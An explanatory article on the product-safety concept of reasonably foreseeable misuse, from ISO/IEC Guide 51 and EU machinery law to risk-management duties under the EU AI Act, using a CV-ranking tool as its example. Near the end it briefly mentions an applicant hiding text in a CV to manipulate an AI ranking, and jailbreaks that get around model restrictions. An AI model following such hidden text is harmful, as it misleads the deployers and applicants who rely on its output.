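# Reasonably foreseeable misuse: from product-safety standards to AI regulation

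## What is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and where did the term come from?

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a product-safety term for use that a supplier did not intend but could have predicted from the way people behave. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defined it in 1990, in a guide for people who write safety standards. European machinery law adopted the term, and the EU AI Act later did too, with a definition that also covers interaction with other systems. Where the term applies, manufacturers have to plan for predictable misuse as well as correct use.

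The manufacturer of a paper shredder tells users in the manual to unplug the machine before clearing a jam, but someone in a hurry will leave it plugged in and pull at the stuck paper. In a home, a small child may push fingers into the slot. The manufacturer did not intend either behavior, but they would not surprise anyone who has watched people use such machines.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of Guide 51, defines the terms for analysing cases like these. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment; in this case, it would be a cut finger. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the turning blades. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs (the jam clears and the blades start with a hand in the way) and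 whether the person can still avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. Because some risk always remains, Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Intended use is use in line with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of use.

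### How the definition changed

Guide 51 has had three editions. The first, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), described misuse as use "under conditions or for purposes not intended by the supplier" that may still happen. Such misuse was "induced by the design of the product", with "common human behaviour" either combining with the design or causing the misuse. The second, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), dropped design from the definition and defined misuse as use in a way the supplier did not intend but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The 2014 edition replaced "may" with "can" but otherwise kept that test.

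| Edition | Harm | Intended use | Source of the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Physical injury, damage to health or property | Use that follows the supplier's specifications and instructions, publicity included | Product design and common human behaviour |
| 1999 | Adds damage to the environment | Use that follows the supplier's information | Readily predictable human behaviour |
| 2014 | Drops the word "physical" | Adds generally understood patterns of use, for products without information | Readily predictable human behaviour, with a note that this includes all types of users |

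The 1990 sentence is awkward and can be read in two ways. It may cover misuse only when the design plays some part, as when a slot is wide enough for people to put their fingers in, or it may also cover misuse that results from common behaviour alone. Under the first reading, a manufacturer could argue that a misuse doesn't count because nothing about the product encouraged it. Since 1999 the definition has ruled out that argument by including any misuse that results from readily predictable behaviour, whatever prompted it. This arguably extended the designer's responsibility to predictable mistakes that the product does nothing to encourage.

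The move from "common" to "readily predictable" points the same way. It shifts the test from how often people behave in a certain way to what the supplier could have known. Few of the people who come near a shredder are toddlers, but it is easy to predict that a toddler will reach into a slot at floor level. "Readily" presumably sets a limit, so that a supplier is not responsible for conduct that only a very inventive analyst would have thought of, though nobody has quantified that limit.

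The Guide does, however, refer drafters to "the collective experience of the end user population", and it calls for committees to gather accident data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and user feedback before drafting begins. Few or no accidents do not necessarily mean that the risk is low. Many suppliers may feel that customers do not use the product as intended, but according to the Guide, designers should still take predictable behaviour into account.

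However, the phrase dropped in 1999 reminded designers that a product can provoke its own misuse, which is the part of the problem they can most directly control. The later editions cover such misuse, but the definition no longer draws attention to it.

The 2014 edition attaches two notes to the definition. The first says that readily predictable behaviour includes that of all types of users, such as older people, children and people with disabilities. The Guide had already mentioned in 1990 that the very young, the elderly and the disabled might need special attention, and in 1999 it had asked drafters to identify them among the likely users. Including them in a note to the definition goes further, because a designer can no longer judge what is predictable by considering only careful, healthy adults. The 2014 edition also introduces the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk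 because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Drafters should consider such people whether a product is meant for them or they merely use it, since they are often unable to understand the hazard. *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014), the announcement of the new edition by the American standards institute ANSI, names this focus as one of the main changes.

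The second note concerns the name. "Reasonably" modifies "foreseeable", but a hasty reader may take the phrase to mean that the misuse is reasonable. In its proposal to revise the 1999 edition, ISO (2008) reported a survey of its consumer policy committee in which members from 10 countries agreed that the phrase should change for this reason. One suggestion was to borrow "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" from the EU's General Product Safety Directive. The 2014 edition kept the old term and recorded in the note that people in consumer safety increasingly say "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

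### The procedure and the order of remedies

Misuse enters the analysis early. The procedure in the 2014 edition runs as follows:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers and other people whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify each hazard, from installation through operation, maintenance and repair to disposal.
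4. Estimate the risk to the users concerned and evaluate whether it is tolerable.
5. If it is not, reduce it until it is.

The sequence starts with the users because what counts as predictable depends on who they are. Some hazards arise only when someone misuses the product, so an analyst who listed hazards from the manual alone would miss them. A measure against one risk can create another, so the analyst may have to repeat the steps.

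ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority for the last step: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. On the shredder, safe design might mean a slot too narrow for a child's finger. A protective device might be a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the cover to clear a jam. The information for users would be the label about unplugging the machine. The manufacturer may move down the list only where the higher measure cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough.

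The Guide has included the ranking since its first edition in 1990, which had an extra level for protection separate from the product, such as goggles or gloves, and already put warnings last. The 1999 edition listed the order without explaining it. In the survey, Gail O'Bryen of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission responded that the Guide should demonstrate why designing a hazard out is better than the alternatives. The 2014 edition changes the order from a recommendation ("should") to a requirement ("shall") and gives reasons for it: measures built into the product are likely to stay effective, experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow the information at all.

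These reasons matter most in cases of misuse. A sentence in the manual is a weak response to foreseeable misuse, because a warning works only if the user reads, understands and follows it, and some users can be expected not to. ISO/IEC accept that users help reduce risk by following the supplier's information, but they do not allow that information to replace design or guards. Adding more text does not help much, since unnecessary information makes the essential warnings less valuable.

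Warnings are still useful for the risk that remains. They should describe the hazard, the harm and what happens if the user ignores them. Instructions can also help after misuse has happened, such as the Guide's example of what to do when someone has swallowed bleach.

### From standards committees to designers

Guide 51 does not bind manufacturers directly. ISO and IEC wrote it for the committees that draft standards, though they also recommend it to designers and regulators as a reference. A committee has to decide who will carry out the risk assessment. For known hazards, it can do the assessment itself and write the results into a standard for one type of product. The designer then follows a specific requirement, such as a maximum slot width, that already accounts for the foreseen misuse. Alternatively, the committee can supply a method and leave the assessment to the manufacturer, in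 which case the designer has to predict the misuse.

For machinery, that method is ISO 12100. The edition now in force, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), uses Guide 51's definition of misuse, with "designer" in place of "supplier". The designer must first determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them. The standard is based on the assumption that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody does anything about it.

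Intended use and foreseeable misuse were not always defined separately. A European forerunner from 1991, which ISO reissued as *Safety of machinery* (1992), covered foreseeable misuse within its definition of intended use, with a note on typical behaviour that left out deliberate misuse. A designer could easily miss a duty placed inside another definition, and defining misuse separately makes it a separate task.

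Guide 51 applies to IEC committees in the same way, since IEC is its joint publisher. The best-known IEC series in this field is IEC 61508, on functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working correctly. In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft revision of the part that defines the series' terms, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The series also matters to machine designers because a 2024 draft of ISO 12100 cites the software part of IEC 61508 among the documents whose content counts as a requirement.

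Legislation turns the analysis into a legal duty. The European Union's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended in the instructions for use" that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. It therefore judges misuse against the manual, whereas Guide 51 judges it against the supplier's intention. A manufacturer gains little by writing a very restrictive manual to escape responsibility, because every predictable use that the manual excludes counts as foreseeable misuse.

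Manufacturers must consider such misuse when they design the machine and when they draft the instructions. They must build the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk and, where appropriate, warn of wrong uses that experience has shown might occur. The order of remedies is the same as in Guide 51. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short statement from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, concludes that machinery standards should cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Otherwise a manufacturer could follow a standard fully and still not meet all of its legal duty.

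Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive for machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. It keeps the definition of misuse almost word for word; the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) differs only in covering "machinery or a related product". The wording of the first remedy is stricter, as the copy published by Certifico, an Italian compliance website, shows. Under the Directive a manufacturer had to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible"; under the Regulation it must eliminate hazards and may minimise risks only if elimination is not possible. The Regulation also requires instructions to take foreseeable misuse into account and, for non-professional operators, to use wording suited to the education and acumen one can reasonably expect of them.

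### Revisions since 2014

The third edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), is still current. It reached ISO's "confirmed" stage on 14 July 2025. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it, covering settings where people, machines and their surroundings jointly reduce risk.

ISO 12100 is being revised, and the 2010 edition remains current until a new one appears. The first draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), extends the scope to artificial intelligence and cybersecurity but leaves the definition of foreseeable misuse unchanged. It failed at CEN, the European standards committee, and a second draft failed at both CEN and ISO, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). A third draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 14 September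 2026, and Certifico lists 15 September as the closing date for voting.

One disputed point is when a manufacturer may stop reducing a risk. Under Guide 51, reduction stops once the risk is tolerable, and cost-effectiveness is among the factors that decide what is tolerable. Machinery law aims to eliminate risks or reduce them as far as possible. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that the French Ministry of Labour objected to a new diagram in the draft because it would let a manufacturer declare a risk tolerable and so bypass the reduction steps that the Regulation demands. The diagram is unchanged in the third draft. In a case of foreseeable misuse, a manufacturer who judges the risk from a careless user tolerable could stop there under the Guide, but under the Regulation would still have to ask whether a better design could remove the hazard.

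## What does the EU AI Act require of providers?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats some AI systems much as machinery law treats machines. Before selling such a system, a company must assess it against a list of requirements and affix a CE marking to show that it complies. The company must then monitor how the system performs in use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices at the top level, most recently certain image generators, and sets no rules for minimal-risk systems. The duties that mention reasonably foreseeable misuse apply to high-risk systems, one level below the bans.

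A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as one of its examples. A system can also be high-risk because of its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists these purposes, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit.

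Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, the firm is the provider and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer. The applicants are neither, although a bad ranking harms them most. A person who ignores a shredder's manual is usually the one who gets hurt, but an employer who misuses a ranking tool may never notice any harm, so the provider probably can't rely on customer complaints to find out what goes wrong.

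### How the definition differs from Guide 51

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, currently defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool instructs recruiters to read every application and treat the ranking as advice. A recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will probably read only the top 20. The provider did not intend this but could easily have predicted it.

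The AI Act compares a use with the system's intended purpose, rather than only with the instructions as the Machinery Directive does. The intended purpose depends on the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation together. If the firm's advertisements promise that the tool will do the shortlisting by itself, leaving applications unread may be part of the intended purpose, regardless of the manual. The European Parliament had proposed a narrower comparison, with the intended purpose "as indicated in instructions for use" (in the copy published by Digital Policy Alert), but the final law omits those words. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, criticises the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse for not explaining whether the intention is that of the provider, the deployer or a third party. However, the definition of intended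 purpose refers to the use "intended by the provider".

The AI Act replaces Guide 51's "readily predictable" behaviour with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. This makes the definition slightly circular and may also require more of providers. Behaviour is readily predictable if it comes to mind without much effort, whereas reasonable foresight might require some research. Teichmann's 2026 article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the test to negligence law, where a person's fault depends partly on what they should have foreseen. But Recital 65, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, still uses the older phrase. It describes misuse as use that may reasonably be expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It adds that the provider should consider the characteristics and use of the particular system, so general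 knowledge of how people treat software isn't enough. The difference between the two tests is therefore probably small in practice.

The addition of other systems is a bigger change, because misuse under Guide 51 always results from human behaviour, while under the Act it can also result from a connection between two pieces of software. For example, an employer's personnel system might use the tool's scores to automatically reject everyone below a certain number. The ranking would then no longer be advice, even though no recruiter had decided to ignore the instructions. A provider therefore has to consider which systems its customers are likely to connect, as well as what users will do.

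### The steps of Article 9

Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system: a documented process that the provider repeats and updates throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four steps:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose;
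- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in such use and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, based on data from monitoring the system after its release;
- (d) adopt appropriate and targeted measures to address the risks identified under point (a).

The Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, by probability and severity, but Article 3 does not define harm. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) proposes counting any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights as harm. Schuett analysed the Commission's original proposal and used Guide 51 to fill gaps like this one because the two risk management processes are so similar. In Schuett's view, a risk is "known" if the provider could learn of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a public database of AI incidents. For harm that has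 not happened yet, Schuett suggests as a rule of thumb that the greater the possible impact, the more effort a provider must put into foreseeing it. A provider should go through the steps at least twice, once during development and once before release, and must stop if it cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Article 9(3) limits all of Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. This probably excludes less than it seems to, because a provider can supply information about almost any misuse it can foresee.

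Article 9(5) sets the target. The measures under point (d) must leave an acceptable residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. To get there, the provider must:

1. eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

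This is Guide 51's order of remedies, with training added. Schuett's example is a language model that produces toxic text. The provider could first fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour), then add a safety filter, and finally inform users. When choosing measures, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the context in which the system will probably operate.

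The Act requires less than Guide 51 in one respect. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether, "in view of its intended purpose", the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The Guide's note on all types of users also covers a child who gets hold of a product meant for adults.

### Instructions and human oversight

Two further articles mention misuse. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The ranking tool's manual would have to explain that recruiters short of time may read only the top of the list, and that suitable applicants may lose their chance as a result. Telling recruiters to read everything would not be enough. According to recital 65, the aim is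 for the deployer to know of such circumstances and take them into account.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a more demanding aim for human oversight, which is "to prevent or minimise" the risks that may emerge in intended use or foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications shows this tendency, so Article 14 directly names at least one common form of misuse.

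Under Article 14, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces from a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

### Must the provider reduce the risks of misuse?

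Point (b) of Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of misuse, but point (d) requires measures only against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only the intended purpose. On a literal reading, the provider of the ranking tool could conclude that recruiters will leave most applications unread, judge the risk serious and still have no duty under Article 9 to change the tool.

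There are reasonable arguments for this narrow reading. The cross-reference in point (d) is clear, and the residual-risk test in Article 9(5) applies to the measures under that point. The testing rules also refer to the intended purpose, requiring a provider to test whether the system performs consistently for that purpose, against metrics suited to it. The provider would still need the results of evaluating misuse for the instructions and for human oversight. Lawmakers might reasonably have decided that a provider should design for correct use, and should warn deployers about other uses and help them supervise the system. Recital 65 weighs against this reading, but a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot create a duty by itself.

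The case for a wider duty begins with Article 9(5)(a), which requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2". This refers to the whole of paragraph 2, and only points (b) and (c) mention evaluation. But the phrase alone doesn't settle the question, because evaluation under point (b) also covers the risks of intended use. On the narrow reading, the phrase may therefore mean only risks identified under point (a) and evaluated under point (b).

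Recital 65 is stronger evidence that providers have a duty to implement measures against misuse. It describes a process in which the provider "implements mitigation measures" in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It adds that measures against misuse should not require specific additional training of the system, though it encourages providers to consider such training. That exception would be pointless if providers had no duty to implement such measures.

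The literal reading also has an odd consequence for point (c). If the provider learned from its monitoring that employers were using the ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss, it would have to evaluate the risk, but Article 9 would not require it to respond. In Guide 51, by contrast, risk reduction follows whenever the evaluation shows that a risk is not tolerable.

### How the wording came about

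The problem did not arise in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, because point (a) covered the known and foreseeable risks of each high-risk system without reference to the intended purpose. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reproduces the residual-risk test, then in Article 9(4), which required the residual risk to be acceptable provided that the system was used for its intended purpose "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse".

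The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to narrow this. Schuett reports that its French presidency, and then the Czech one, proposed deleting point (b) and removing the words about use and misuse from the residual-risk test. They also restricted point (a) to the risks most likely to occur in view of the intended purpose, which Schuett thought seemed to follow from deleting point (b). The Parliament's amendments mostly concerned how much a provider must do.

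| Element | Commission, 2021 | Proposed changes | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify, point (a) | Known and foreseeable risks of each system | Council: those most likely to occur in view of the intended purpose. Parliament: "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks of use for the intended purpose |
| Evaluation of misuse risks, point (b) | Required | Council: delete | Required |
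| Residual-risk test | Acceptable risk in intended use or foreseeable misuse | Council: delete the reference to use and misuse. Parliament: "reasonably judged" acceptable | Acceptable risk, with no mention of misuse |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | Council: risks "identified and evaluated". Parliament: as far as technically feasible | Includes both changes |
| Limit to risks the provider can reasonably mitigate | None | Council: add | Added |

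The final law combines two texts that were each consistent. It has the Commission's point (b), but its point (a) resembles the Council's version, which the Council wrote assuming that point (b) would be deleted. The mismatch looks more like an accident of negotiation than a decision to let providers ignore the misuse they have evaluated. But the history also gives some support to the opposing view. When the negotiators kept point (b), they could have kept misuse in the residual-risk test too, and they did not. The words "identified and evaluated" also come from the Council's text, so whoever wrote them was probably not thinking of misuse.

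The academic literature gives only limited help. Schuett treats risk management measures as a response to all the risks that a provider has identified and evaluated, including those from misuse, but analysed a proposal that still included misuse in the residual-risk test. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wrote before the final negotiations, and they address how far a provider must reduce a risk. Teichmann discusses the adopted text and takes the wider view that a provider should respond to foreseeable misuse with design safeguards, limits on use or at least warnings, and that failing to do so could make the system non-compliant.

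On balance, the wider reading is more convincing because it gives every part of Article 9 a function and is consistent with recital 65. It is also safer for a provider to follow. The practical difference is smaller than the dispute suggests, since Articles 13 and 14 apply on either reading, but the narrow reading removes the duty to try to reduce the risk through design first. The provider of the ranking tool could then rely on a warning and an override button, which is roughly what Guide 51 tells suppliers not to do when a better design is available. On the wider reading, the provider would have to consider changing the tool, for example by hiding the score until the recruiter has opened the application.

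### How much reduction is enough?

If providers must reduce the risks of misuse, they also need to know when they may stop. The Commission's proposal required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more measure. They point to medical devices, where in 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that allowed manufacturers to weigh costs. The revised European version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they were unsure where to stop, and at least one consultant advised keeping the economic analysis in a separate document.

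Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's wording, based on reasonableness, as long as uncertainty counts in favour of precaution. They also suggested a compromise from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may refuse a safety measure only if the burden of the measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The final law includes the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but not its "reasonably judged".

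Teichmann nevertheless interprets the adopted text as a rule of reasonable practicability. The best support for this is the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) and the instruction in Article 9(4) to strike "an appropriate balance" between measures. Article 9(5) itself mentions technical feasibility but not cost. Hiding the score until someone opens the application is technically easy, but it would make the tool slower and harder to sell. Lost sales are irrelevant on a strict reading, but on Teichmann's they could justify leaving the score visible if they were far out of proportion to the harm to applicants.

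### Where intended purpose ends and misuse begins

All these duties apply only if the system is high-risk. For systems on the Annex III list, that depends on the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, explain that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. A system therefore does not become high-risk merely because some customers will predictably use it for a high-risk task.

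The draft tries to prevent providers from marketing a system for every use while excluding high-risk uses only in the terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A statement in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or the product's positioning effectively promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

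Foreseeability therefore matters for classification too, although the draft formally excludes misuse from it. For example, an employer might use a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs. If the provider advertises the chatbot for any office task, screening may be within the intended purpose, in which case the provider has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the screening is misuse and doesn't make the chatbot high-risk. Article 9 then doesn't require the provider to evaluate that misuse, however predictable it is.

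Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of its assistant Copilot for filtering job applications, but someone in a company uses it that way anyway. The company may then have to take over the provider's duties. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

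The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists steps that the Commission took under the Act in November 2026, and adopting the guidelines is not among them. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be an obvious place to say whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse.

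### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of the reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others, including prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, were still in development.

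## Does deliberate abuse count as foreseeable misuse?

The recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications is in a hurry and means no harm, but another might use the same tool to keep out older applicants, knowing that this breaks discrimination law. The provider can predict that too, since employers discriminated before they had such software. General guidance for European standards writers excludes knowingly unlawful use from foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's definition has no such exception, and an amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026 requires providers to guard against one kind of deliberate abuse.

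### The narrow reading

The clearest source for the narrow reading is CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a short guide for people who draft European standards. It describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. The user may depart from the instructions on purpose, but in good faith. The guide defines abuse as use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate, or that the user fully knows to be unlawful. Under this guidance, neither standards writers nor manufacturers need to consider abuse, except in fields such as security.

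This description of abuse combines use that nobody could anticipate with use that is knowingly unlawful. Excluding unforeseeable use changes nothing, because every version of the concept already leaves it out. Excluding knowingly unlawful use matters much more, because a manufacturer may be able to predict it. The wording also doesn't clearly cover a recruiter who screens out older applicants without realising that the law forbids it. The recruiter is acting unlawfully but isn't "fully aware" of breaking the law, and the remark about good faith suggests that this is foreseeable misuse.

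There are sensible reasons for the exclusion. A kitchen knife manufacturer cannot prevent stabbings and still sell a knife that cuts. Criminal law already deals with the attacker, and someone determined to do harm will look for a way around any guard. These reasons are weaker for software, because a provider can often block one use without making the product worse for everyone else, and can usually change the product after selling it.

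The guidance also has little authority over the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC offer "common understandings" instead of definitions, set no requirements and tell committees to take the relevant EU law into account. They suggested that the text could inform a revision of Guide 51, but the definition in the current edition does not mention lawfulness.

The guidance compares abuse with "abnormal use", a term from IEC 62366-1, the standard on designing medical devices for safe use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, quotes the standard's definition of abnormal use as a conscious, intentional act or omission that violates normal use and is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control". The standard's examples include sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information. The institute also gives the example of a hospital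 technician who turns off a respirator's alarms because they are distracting.

The comparison is only partly apt. The technician acts deliberately and dangerously but may have no bad intent, and the definition of abnormal use depends on whether a better interface could prevent the act, not on whether the act is lawful. Abnormal use is outside the scope of IEC 62366-1, but the Johner Institute explains that if it is foreseeable, the manufacturer still has to address it under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

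### The wide reading

The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), doesn't mention lawfulness or good faith. Lawmakers had time to add either limit, since CEN and CENELEC approved their guidance in August 2021, almost three years before the Act was adopted. But the omission is only weak evidence that lawmakers meant to include deliberate abuse, because they may never have seen the guidance.

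Notes in two standards seem to support the wide reading. According to the Johner Institute, foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971 can be intentional or unintentional. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, the planned European standard on AI risk management, adds a similar note to the Act's definition (previewed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*). The draft lists this note among its changes to the Act's wording, so it records the drafters' view and isn't part of the law, and they may still change it.

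However, an intentional act need not be malicious. The hurried recruiter ignores the instructions intentionally but without malice. CEN and CENELEC also accept that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but they exclude bad faith. The notes are therefore compatible with both readings. The Johner Institute's examples of the "bad user" whom ISO 14971 covers are someone who uses a device for an unforeseen purpose, ignores safety instructions or skips required training. None of these people has to wish anyone harm. But sabotage is on the list of abnormal uses, and the institute says foreseeable abnormal use belongs in the risk analysis, so at least some malicious acts belong there too.

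The purpose of the analysis gives a stronger argument for counting deliberate abuse as foreseeable misuse. The Act lists fundamental rights among the things that providers must protect. A recruiter who abuses a ranking tool in bad faith harms the applicants, and the recruiter's guilt is no reason to protect them less.

The word "reasonably" keeps the wide reading from requiring providers to plan for every conceivable crime, and Article 9(3) also limits the duties to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate. How much the word "reasonably" excludes depends on what evidence makes an act foreseeable. The Johner Institute suggests that an action that has occurred once would have to count as reasonably foreseeable, a strict rule that would cover most known forms of abuse of AI systems.

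### What Article 15 covers separately

The Act treats some deliberate abuse as a cybersecurity issue. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions attacks such as tampering with training data and crafting inputs to make a model err. An applicant who hides text in a CV so that the software ranks it first is making such an attack. Article 15 does not cover a recruiter who uses a working tool to discriminate, because the recruiter is authorised to use it and exploits no vulnerability.

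| Conduct | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads only the top of the list to save time | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Does not apply |
| A recruiter screens out older applicants, unaware that this is illegal | Unclear, probably foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse | Does not apply |
| A recruiter does the same, knowing that it is illegal | Abuse | Foreseeable misuse, if predictable | Does not apply |
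| An applicant hides text in a CV to manipulate the ranking | Abuse, if the applicant knows it is unlawful; security may be an exception | Possibly foreseeable misuse | Applies |

Article 15 protects the system from interference and leaves out most of what an authorised user might do with it. The fact that lawmakers put malicious conduct in a separate article is therefore weak support for the narrow reading. If foreseeable misuse excluded bad faith, the recruiter in the third row would fall under neither rule. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, are harder to classify because they resemble attacks but often come from paying customers rather than unauthorised third parties.

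The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the distinction more important. It adds a provision to Article 42 under which a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provision doesn't mention Article 9, so a provider can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements and still have to evaluate how its own customers might abuse the system.

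### Why general-purpose AI strains the distinction

Both readings assume that a product has a purpose from which a user can depart. That purpose is easy to identify for a shredder or a ranking tool. But a general-purpose chatbot writes letters, code, jokes and legal summaries, and its provider may advertise it for almost anything. If the provider states few limits, most uses are not clearly misuse, even when they are harmful.

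In practice, providers set the limits in their terms of use by prohibiting fraud, harassment and so on. Prohibiting fraud makes it misuse, which the provider may then have to foresee. If the terms don't mention fraud, there is room to argue that it was an intended use, though no regulator is likely to let a company benefit from that omission. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address part of this problem, but only for deciding whether a system is high-risk.

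A test of good faith is also hard to apply to such a system. Someone who asks for a convincing email from a bank may be a fraudster or may be training staff to recognise fraud. The request and the output can be identical, so the provider often can't tell abuse from legitimate use. Safeguards have to respond to what people type and to patterns in their behaviour, and they will sometimes stop honest users. A designer would therefore have trouble guarding against honest mistakes while ignoring abuse.

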